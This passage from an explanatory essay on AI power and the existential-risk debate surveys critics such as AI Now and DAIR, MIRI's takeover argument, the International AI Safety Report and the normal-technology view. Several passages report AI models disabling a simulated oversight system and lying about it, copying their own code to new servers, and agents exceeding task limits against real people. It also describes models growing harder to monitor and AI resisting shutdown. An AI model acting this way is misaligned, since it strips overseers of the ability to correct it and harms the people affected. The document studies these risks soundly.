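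Some of the institute's 2025 claims are less convincing now. It said that no profitable uses of AI were even on the horizon, and it emphasized the technology's failures at basic tasks. Since then AI has become far more capable, and Epoch AI reports rapid growth in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, though revenue is not profit. This weakens the claim that AI is mostly hype but strengthens the claim about power, because a system that can do a skilled person's job gives its owner more leverage than one that can't.

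The ownership figures also do not show that the owners can do as they like. Meta has no cloud business, but the other four compete for cloud customers, so each has less power than a monopolist would. Anthropic, for example, can use the rivalry between Google and Amazon to negotiate better terms. Customers may gain from this competition, but it gives call-centre workers and benefits claimants, who are not customers, no way to object.

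The AI Now Institute has not published another general survey since *Artificial Power*. Its *Research Archives* list narrower work on gig platforms in nursing, the security risks of AI agents and, in April 2026, how American states and cities can stop the expansion of data centres. Its *Analysis Archives* also list a July 2026 study of military targeting, made with the monitoring group Airwars.

The turn to data centres makes tactical sense because a company can release a model without asking anyone, whereas a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, which gives opponents something to block. In October 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the state's data-centre moratorium at the People's AI Assembly, a public event that AI Now organised with the media group More Perfect Union. The AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* collect the coverage. A moratorium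 is the closest equivalent in this debate to the funder's control over the SPICE balloon, although it may only move construction elsewhere.

### Research power

Companies rarely need to forbid a line of research, because they can influence what gets studied through their control of computing power. Around 2012, researchers saw that existing methods improved a great deal with more data and more computing power. The AI Now Institute argues that "bigger is better" then became the field's measure of progress because it suited the firms that could afford to build at that scale. A doctoral student without access to thousands of chips could study something smaller, ask a company for access, or work for one.

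Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry has a much larger share of model building. It produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Daly's *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026).

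Outsiders also depend on companies for basic facts. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for the computing power used in training, and many of those without one are among the newest leading models. Among the models with a figure, the seven that used the most computing power all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. A university researcher studying whether larger models are more dangerous may therefore lack a reliable measure of their size.

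Sometimes the control is more direct. Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. On either account, an employer whose business depended on language models had a say in whether its staff could publish criticism of them.

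Gebru launched DAIR a year later, and its researchers soon set out how they wanted to work in *Towards truly community-centered research*, an illustrated booklet organised around seven principles: community, trust and time, knowledge production, redistribution, accountability, interrogating power, and imagination. Each principle comes with questions for researchers to ask themselves. Under "interrogating power", researchers ask whose power they are questioning, which power structures their work legitimises, and whether it helps people outside research to ask questions instead of only answering them.

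The first principle is the most radical because it puts people who have experienced a technology's harms in charge of research on its ethics. DAIR warns against "parachuting", in which academics visit a community, collect its knowledge and leave with the credit. It therefore wants to pay collaborators, share platforms with them and stay accountable to them after publication.

DAIR's staff include people whom a conventional laboratory would probably have treated only as interview subjects. According to DAIR, Adrienne Williams delivered parcels for Amazon before she won a fellowship to study the company's treatment of drivers' wages. Another researcher, Asmelash Teka, runs a small machine-translation company that DAIR says outperforms the large firms' general systems. DAIR wants many such organisations to build small models for particular tasks and keep the profits where the data came from.

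This approach resembles Wynne's study of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who knew things about peat and sheep that the government's scientists had missed. Both rely on first-hand experience, which is a good guide to what an app does to a driver's pay but a poorer guide to harms that have not happened yet or that happen inside a model. Nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI, so research driven by those already harmed would tend to leave that risk out, whether or not it is serious.

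### Discursive power

The AI Now Institute argues that three stories protect the AI industry. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is coming soon whatever anyone does. The second is that the United States has to win a race against China, and the third is that regulation stifles innovation. Each makes a political choice look like a necessity. A city council that doubts the value of a data centre, for instance, has to argue about national security and the future of medicine as well as the developer's tax exemption.

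Jack Stilgoe extends the argument to warnings of catastrophe. In *Technological risks are not the end of the world*, a 2024 essay in *Science*, he argues that AI's risks are being imagined in ways that serve a technoscientific elite, meaning the people who build, fund and advise on the technology. Warnings about a future superintelligence can benefit the people building AI, because they imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful and make its builders the natural people to consult. Future harms also have no victims yet who can sue.

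Stilgoe connects this to Beck's organised irresponsibility, in which many parties produce a harm together and nobody answers for it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software wrongly moves a patient down a waiting list. The software came from a vendor that had built it on a model rented from an AI developer. The developer had told customers in its terms to check the output, but the nurse who was supposed to check it had eighty other cases that day. Each party can blame someone else, and the patient may never learn that software was involved.

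Calling an AI "rogue" implies that the machine itself may be among those to blame. Anirudh Dinesh objects to this in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, which discusses a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He rejects the idea that an AI escaped its sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, and blames a series of poor human decisions. Boyan Milanov of AI Now likewise holds companies responsible when they fail to apply standard security measures.

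These arguments are in slight tension with Beck's. If an investigator can trace the human decisions, then somebody can answer for the harm, and the problem is the lack of a law that makes them do so. A human mistake also doesn't rule out a dangerous machine. Engineers who fail to contain an AI system are to blame for the harm it does, but it still matters what kind of system it was and whether it was trying to escape.

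Both sides of this debate can cite events from September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the technology. All three men worked for Anthropic or had just left it, roughly as a critic of discursive power would predict. But Coxon gave up his job to accuse his employer, which would be an unusual way to promote its product.

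Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress other people. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Tim Scott (2026) makes a related complaint about two industry letters, one in favour of "open" AI and the other of "safe" AI. Scott argues that the letters lead to the same future, even though they seem to disagree. Such a debate between two groups of companies can leave out everybody who would prefer neither position.

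The industry does not control the conversation. In October and November 2026, AI Now's staff appeared in the New York Times and WIRED and on NPR and C-SPAN, and the mayor of New York City spoke at their event. Critics with that much access have discursive power of their own, even if they have far less money than the industry.

### How AI safety became a community

Discursive power depends on people who share a vocabulary. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described how AI safety gained such people. They call the field an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The related idea of an epistemic culture comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who showed that particle physicists and molecular biologists decide what they know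 in very different ways.

Ahmed and her colleagues worked qualitatively. They first traced three ideas that brought separate groups together: existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. They then examined four sites where the community recruits members and makes knowledge:

- **Online community-building.** Career advisers encourage talented people to work on AI risk, and web forums give them somewhere to learn the arguments and earn a reputation.
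- **Forecasting.** People estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. Others can then quote the number without the guesses behind it.
- **Research papers.** Authors turn broad worries about control into technical problems that other researchers can work on and cite.
- **Prize competitions.** Funders offer money for solutions or arguments, which draws in newcomers and tells them which questions matter.

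Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another. A student might find the subject through a career adviser, learn its assumptions on a forum, enter a competition and end up working for a company or a government office. According to Princeton CITP's summary of the research, members have a lasting voice in the debate about AI because they have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. The researchers argue that anyone who wants to evaluate the members' claims needs to understand their culture, which combines moral conviction with claims of knowledge.

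Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The drawbacks include slow journals and departmental boundaries, while the strengths presumably include reviewers who don't already share an author's premises.

Prize competitions complicate the view that funders concerned with AI risk are closed to outside criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates about AI. FTX collapsed two months later. The fund had invited outsiders to prove it wrong, although it still framed the question and would have judged the answers.

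Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe one community in detail and did not examine parallel ones in depth. Their study can therefore show that AI safety has recruiting channels, favoured methods and shared moral commitments, but not that it has more of these than AI ethics or STS.

*Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), by the STS scholar Vassilis Galanos, covers the years 2014 to 2018, when people such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI threatened humanity's existence. Galanos argues that the prestige they had earned in other fields carried over to AI and helped make the threat a matter of public concern. In that sense, existential risk from AI is a social construction, a category that people built and made credible. A socially constructed category can still describe a real danger, as "pandemic" does even though officials decide which outbreaks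 it covers.

Jascha Bareis, whose comparison of national AI strategies appeared earlier, has also written a narrative review of the debate, together with Ackerl and Heil. In a narrative review, scholars use their judgement to select and interpret the literature, without a fixed search that others could repeat. This is useful for tracing how a debate took shape but not for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a different choice of texts might have produced a different story.

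### Whether the origin of a belief matters

Climate science also has funders, conferences, career paths and a shared vocabulary, and its finding that the planet is warming is still true. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The worry about AI is also much older than the companies that now voice it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines would come closer to dominance as they grew more capable.

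STS scholars can fairly reply that explaining a belief was never meant to refute it. David Bloor, a founder of the field's Edinburgh school, set out the principle of symmetry in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Historians had tended to explain false beliefs by social causes, such as class or ambition, and true beliefs by the evidence. Bloor thought scholars should explain both in the same way. On this view, Ahmed and her colleagues could have written much the same study even if they had been certain that AI would kill everyone.

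The principle protects the scholars but is awkward for many of the critics. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the story of AI destroying humanity is "imposed by the AI industry itself". The entrepreneur Stephen Messer, who expects a magical age, claims in *The death of humanity* (2026) that everyone who promotes the extinction story has something to sell. DAIR contrasts "real harms" with "imagined" existential risks. Each explains the other side's belief by its interests and their own by the facts, which is the habit Bloor wanted scholars to give up.

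Bloor also asked sociologists to apply their explanations to themselves. DAIR received $800,000 from the MacArthur Foundation in 2025 for 22 months, according to the foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. It has a podcast, a network of fellows, its own vocabulary and a strong moral purpose, so a sociologist could describe it much as Ahmed and her colleagues described AI safety. Gebru has said she expects DAIR to one day take a position that offends someone powerful in philanthropy, and she has looked for other sources of income. None of this makes her findings about Amazon drivers false.

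The source of a warning does matter when listeners can't check the claim themselves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a kind of AI is catastrophically dangerous, and a company then warns that it is. If the company would issue that warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the listener should raise the estimate to about 14%. If the warning is good for business and the company would issue it 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 5%. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. By the same reasoning, a warning that harms the speaker's own interests, as Coxon's did, deserves more weight.

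Funding can distort a body of evidence even when every researcher is honest. In the case of leaded petrol, the questions that industry-sponsored scientists did not study mattered as much as the answers they gave. This is the critics' strongest argument about research power because it does not depend on anyone being insincere. It also applies to safety research inside AI companies, and it supports funding independent research on catastrophic risks as much as on wages or surveillance.

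Whether the danger is real has to be settled by evidence, not by the motives of the people who warn about it. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, calls claims of extinction unsubstantiated and points to established methods of risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*. That is a better objection than one about motives, because a safety researcher can answer it with tests and arguments. Surveys, such as the one from University College London, can measure how many AI researchers believe AI could cause extinction. Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a separate empirical question.

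Much of the industry has fought such talk, which is a further problem for the idea that it serves the industry. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that a panic about AI was being used to demand regulation. He compared some of those who warned of disaster to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because rules that only large companies could afford would protect them from start-ups. In 2024 his firm opposed a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harms. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

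A critic can reply that an elite has factions, and that a start-up investor and an established lab want different rules. That explains Andreessen's position but not that of Google or OpenAI, which could have afforded to comply. OpenAI's conduct fits Stilgoe's argument better. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next year, his company opposed a state bill that would have given it legal duties to prevent catastrophes, arguing that the federal government should handle such matters.

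## The existential-risk view and where it parts from the STS view

The argument that AI could wipe out humanity is about how very capable machines would behave. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states it bluntly. MIRI is a nonprofit that has studied the technical side of the question for two decades. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

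### The argument, premise by premise

MIRI's case comes down to four premises:

1. AI may come to exceed people in most abilities.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Many goals would give it reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. The failure could be irreversible.

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having beaten the weakest human professional to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding chips to a computer is far easier than evolving a larger human skull, which has to fit through the birth canal. AI can also help design better AI, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who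 think 10,000 times as fast as people do and so get through about two hundred years of work every week. It concedes that they would get through less than this if they had to wait for experiments.

MIRI uses "goal" to mean only that a system keeps steering events towards a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish doesn't need feelings about winning to change its plan whenever an opponent gets in the way. MIRI expects the same persistence from any AI that can finish long, difficult projects, because such projects keep running into obstacles.

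Developers can't write the goal they want directly into such a system. They set up a learning process that rewards good results, and nobody can yet read the finished network well enough to tell what it has learned to pursue. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give an example in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. MIRI compares this kind of failure to evolution, which favoured people who had more surviving children but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

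Whatever an AI's goal is, the AI is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more energy and computers. People who try to switch it off or retrain it are therefore obstacles to that goal. The AI could kill people without malice, just as builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site without thinking about it.

Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. MIRI thinks this method won't work for superintelligence, because a system more capable than its makers could behave well until it was able to take over, and if the failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. MIRI compares safety tests in a confined setting to judging whether somebody would abuse power by watching them play a board game.

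The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who thinks each is 50% likely, given the ones before it, should put the danger at about 6%. At 80% each, the figure is 41%. A figure above 90% requires each premise to be about 97.5% likely. MIRI would answer that many routes lead to the same disaster, so blocking one leaves the others open. Even so, people's estimates are rough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes in support, has given a 10% chance within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%.

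I. J. Good's feedback loop and the speed of transistors make the first premise fairly easy to believe. The second is easier to dispute, since today's systems mostly do what people ask. MIRI replies that training changes a system's surface behaviour, just as a trainer can teach a tiger not to attack him without making it care whether he survives. That may be true, but then good behaviour by current systems is almost no evidence of safety, which makes the claim hard to test. It could still be correct, but an outsider has little reason to be 97.5% sure of it.

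### A more cautious statement

The *International AI Safety Report* gives no overall probability. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. They include Hinton, who fears extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who think superintelligence is the wrong thing to plan for.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in extinction. Others think it implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disaster would require three conditions together:

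- **Capability.** The AI can evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from shutting it down.
- **Propensity.** It tends to use those abilities against human control, because somebody directs it to or because its goals have gone wrong.
- **Opportunity.** People have deployed it where it can do great harm, for instance with access to cloud computers or permission to move money.

The condition about opportunity brings the argument closer to STS, because companies and governments decide what an AI system is allowed to access. Bengio and his co-authors warn that competition may push companies and governments to cut back on expensive or slow safeguards. A scholar who studies how firms make such decisions could therefore help prevent loss of control without settling whether machines can have goals.

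The laboratory evidence in early 2026 was suggestive but limited. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied code to new servers after researchers had told it the code was its own. Bengio and his co-authors judged that current systems could not operate independently for as long as loss of control would require. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

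Part of that judgement is out of date. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are still far from being able to run undetected for months against human opposition, but the gap has narrowed faster than most institutions can write rules.

### Why loss of control comes first

In MIRI's view, it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), or whether the builder's country is a democracy. It writes that "if anyone builds ASI, everyone dies". If that is right, it no longer matters how the gains would have been shared, and the AI Now Institute's questions, such as who owns the chips and who sets call-centre workers' schedules, are secondary, however serious they are.

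The same point follows from a calculation that doesn't require MIRI's confidence. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who might have lived later. But STS scholars distrust multiplying harm by probability when the probability is a guess, as it is here. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected toll falls to 800,000, and there is no record of past extinctions to help anyone choose between the two figures.

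The ranking also depends on the builders losing control. If the owner of a superintelligent system could reliably direct it, who owned it might be the most important political question in the world. Even if MIRI is right, a few companies would still be deciding to take the risk on behalf of people who had no say.

This ranking affects what the field studies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that many AI safety researchers describe their aim broadly, as reducing harm from AI, yet tend to treat work on bias, privacy and private concentrations of power as marginal. They propose that any project that aims to reduce harm from AI should count as safety research, and that people working on social harms should take part in political discussions of AI safety. Their proposal would remove an arbitrary boundary, but a funder who can support only one project would still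 have to decide which harm to tackle.

The *International AI Safety Report* has instead narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition drops them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, and Bengio and his co-authors present it as a complement to broader work such as that of a United Nations panel. This division of labour is reasonable, but it also illustrates what STS scholars mean when they ask who decides what counts as a risk, because ministers who read only the 2026 edition would get a narrower list.

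### The policies that follow

People who hold the existential-risk view agree that governments should take the risk seriously but disagree about how far they should go. The mildest measure is to test models for dangerous abilities before release, which most leading developers now do in some form. Governments can also limit what an AI system may do in critical settings, or require a developer to show that its model could not defeat the controls on it.

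MIRI considers all this inadequate. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, which could take several generations. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch" for the most advanced AI projects. Governments would track the necessary chips, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI thinks oversight by the United States and a few allies would not be enough, because an AI built in any country could kill people worldwide.

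An off switch would give somebody the authority to stop a project, the same authority the funder of the SPICE balloon had. But most of responsible innovation's other questions would go unasked. A government could run the switch perfectly without ever considering what a permitted model was for or who would lose a job because of it. The switch would also give great power to whoever controls it, which is a minor drawback if extinction is 90% likely but a much more serious one if the chance is one in ten thousand.

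Bengio and his co-authors recommend no particular policy. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, and the similarity suggests that the two communities' problems overlap more than their different vocabularies imply.

### What happened in 2026

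In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, reported that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. Other organisations had similar incidents, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

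The incident supports a mild form of the premise about unintended goals, since the agents behaved in ways their operators had not intended, but it is weak evidence that AI will seek power. AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and rethinking their design. Anirudh Dinesh and Boyan Milanov blamed human decisions about matters like these in the Hugging Face case. AISI's changes helped enough for it to resume most of its testing by October.

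The December finding is more worrying. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI had warned in May that this kind of oversight would probably erode. Its tests since then indicate that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected.

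The finding that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor bears mainly on the premises about resisting correction and irreversibility. Operators can correct a system only if they notice what it is doing, and they are more likely to notice too late when it is hard to monitor. The finding is much weaker evidence about goals, because a model can be hard to monitor and still do exactly what its developers want. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight matters more than ever because alignment remains unsolved.

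### AI as a normal technology

The main rival forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word allows for enormous effects. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They expect people to be able to keep control of it, as with other tools, and they reject a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. In a debate described in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor represented the view that AI's effects will unfold over decades rather than months.

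Their policy advice is nearly the opposite of MIRI's. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Much of this would mean strengthening existing defences, such as those against ordinary hackers. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse, partly because central control of AI concentrates power. They worry more about people using AI for their own ends, from terrorism to business practices that widen inequality, and would often prefer to make powerful AI more widely available. This puts them close to the critics of concentrated power, although wider access to models would not by itself reduce the power of the companies that own the chips.

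Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to clear up misunderstandings of their essay. They explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They were puzzled that readers had warmed to the essay after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, since their thesis did not depend on one model's performance. They also saw little room for compromise with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, because each worldview can seem almost self-evident to the people who hold it. They are expanding the essay into a book for publication in 2027.

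The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a commentator who agrees that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far but thinks its risks in biology and cybersecurity justify restricting what companies may release. The essay describes the drawbacks of such restrictions and ways to build resilience without them, and acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

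The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. It also denies that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it, or safely put off preparing for risks that look speculative or distant. A 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't show that the essay's forecast is wrong.

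Events since April 2025 offer mixed support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Bengio and his co-authors report that AI spread through the United States faster than the personal computer or the internet had, and that the share of American workers using it rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Rapid uptake with little visible effect on the whole economy fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. The growth in what agents can do is harder to reconcile with strict limits on the speed of progress.

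AISI's December finding is probably the evidence most awkward for them. To control AI without first aligning it, people need to see what it is doing, and that is getting harder. Other controls remain, such as restricting a system's internet access, but restrictions make an agent less useful, so its owners will be tempted to relax them.

Both sides of this dispute can distract from more immediate questions. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and job losses. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, rejects their label altogether and draws attention to its rhetoric. That rhetoric is of some concern because a school told that AI is as normal as electricity may not realise it can still decline to buy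 the technology.

### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of three texts shows how far the disagreement extends beyond forecasts. The texts are *The Problem*, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and a 2022 statement of research philosophy by DAIR, the institute that puts affected communities in charge of research. The table summarizes their comparison on four dimensions.

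| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments stop it | Technology brings endless growth and abundance | Communities shape technology to their needs and can refuse it |
| Social order | Careless developers put everyone in danger | Entrepreneurs and markets benefit everyone, while regulators get in the way | Elites decide, and should share power and resources |
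| Role of science | Brings great progress, but could pass out of human hands | Can solve any material problem | Is always political, and sometimes should build nothing |
| Human agency | Governments acting together, before it is too late | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities organising from below |

Each column reflects a single text, and plenty of people who fear extinction do not share MIRI's certainty.

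Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three texts fatalistic. They also accuse some critical scholars of implying that AI's harms are so deeply rooted that governing it is futile. Yet they describe the same school as favouring regulation and credit it with influencing the European Union's AI Act, so the charge can fit only part of the school. It also fits MIRI poorly. *The Problem* warns about what will happen if nobody acts, which does not imply that action is futile, and it ends with a plan for averting catastrophe.

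Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves prefer pragmatism, in which governments would record the harm AI does, compensate people for it, try out rules on a small scale and revise them in light of the results. They anticipate the objection that some catastrophes become visible only when it is too late. They reply that nuclear regulators updated their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima while also modelling accidents that had not happened. They acknowledge that those regulators had survivable accidents to learn from, and leave open whether AI accidents would also be survivable.

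The existential-risk view differs most sharply from the STS tradition on whether society can afford to learn by trial and error. Collingridge advised choosing designs that tolerate error, and proponents of responsible innovation hope to change course as knowledge grows. Both approaches assume that society will survive its mistakes and be able to correct them. That assumption is sound for hiring software or delivery apps, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it fails in the case that matters most. A worldwide ban could, however, deprive people for generations of the benefits of a technology they might have learned to govern, if MIRI is wrong.

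### Disagreements that evidence can test

Surveys and experiments are unlikely to settle soon whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Other disagreements are about what people and institutions are doing now. Many critics believe that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms, while those who fear extinction tend to think society can deal with both. Critics also say the fear comes from a small, well-funded community, a claim that can be checked against surveys of AI researchers.

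The two sides also disagree about power. MIRI treats an AI that nobody controls as a different danger from an AI that a few people control, but the distinction is less clear if humans gradually lose influence as companies hand more decisions to machines. Finally, supporters of responsible innovation expect programmes and public participation to change what gets built. MIRI relies on governments with the power to shut projects down, and critics of the industry doubt that companies will give up a profitable product at the request of a citizens' panel.

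## Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing combines three claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.
- **Research:** work on extinction takes scientists and grants away from work on present harms.
- **Policy and money:** governments that plan for extinction neglect present harms in their laws, agendas and budgets.

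Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, newspaper readers can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time, even though a minister can't spend the same £100 million on two laboratories.

### The case for distraction, and a reply

The best-known statement of the complaint is a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes the editors as calling narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and comparing them to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors also made the argument about discursive power, and thought that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine weakened the case for regulating the industry. If they were right, more talk of extinction should lead to less regulation of present harms.

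*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of how the distraction might work. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, so people can give a vivid story more weight than it deserves. Many of the people telling the story run AI companies and have a conflict of interest. Some also hold a moral theory, longtermism, which makes improving the distant future a key priority. Jecker and her colleagues report that William MacAskill, one of its leading advocates, concedes that it favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty, so people who accept the theory intend some diversion.

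Jecker and her colleagues give two examples of what gets neglected. In a preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. An average American household could generate a data point every six seconds in 2018, while an average household in Mozambique generated none, so systems trained on such data would tend to overlook Mozambicans' needs. They also ask why people who would halt AI because of the risk of extinction do so little about nuclear weapons or drug-resistant infections. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a BMJ blog post about the paper, they say an ethical critique of AI would do better to start with the growing power of the technology giants.

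However, they recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside everything else. They also don't measure whether attention to extinction diverts attention from present harms. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists in which 58% said that AI tools could entrench bias in research. That result fits poorly with their thesis, because warnings of extinction were widely covered in the news that year. But the poll asked about AI in science, so it provides little evidence of what the scientists thought about extinction.

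Price bases his reply to *Nature* on a rule of risk management he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died in January 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated it at about 1 in 100.

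Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard for AI. Roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept for the whole species. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside therefore has to be extremely sure, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had gathered the expertise for that. He also sees no reason why people can't care about both extinction and present harms. Price has a stake in the argument as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but that doesn't affect whether the rule is sound.

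Price's argument leaves open whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms. At odds of one in ten million, the expected toll among eight billion people is 800 deaths. That would justify some research, but many present harms are larger, so a danger can meet Price's threshold and still deserve only a small part of a budget. He accepts that time and money are finite, and hopes that a joint approach would avoid wasteful specialisation. He and *Nature*'s editors each assume an answer to the question of whether the two causes compete.

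### What headlines do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether attention to extinction reduces public concern about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

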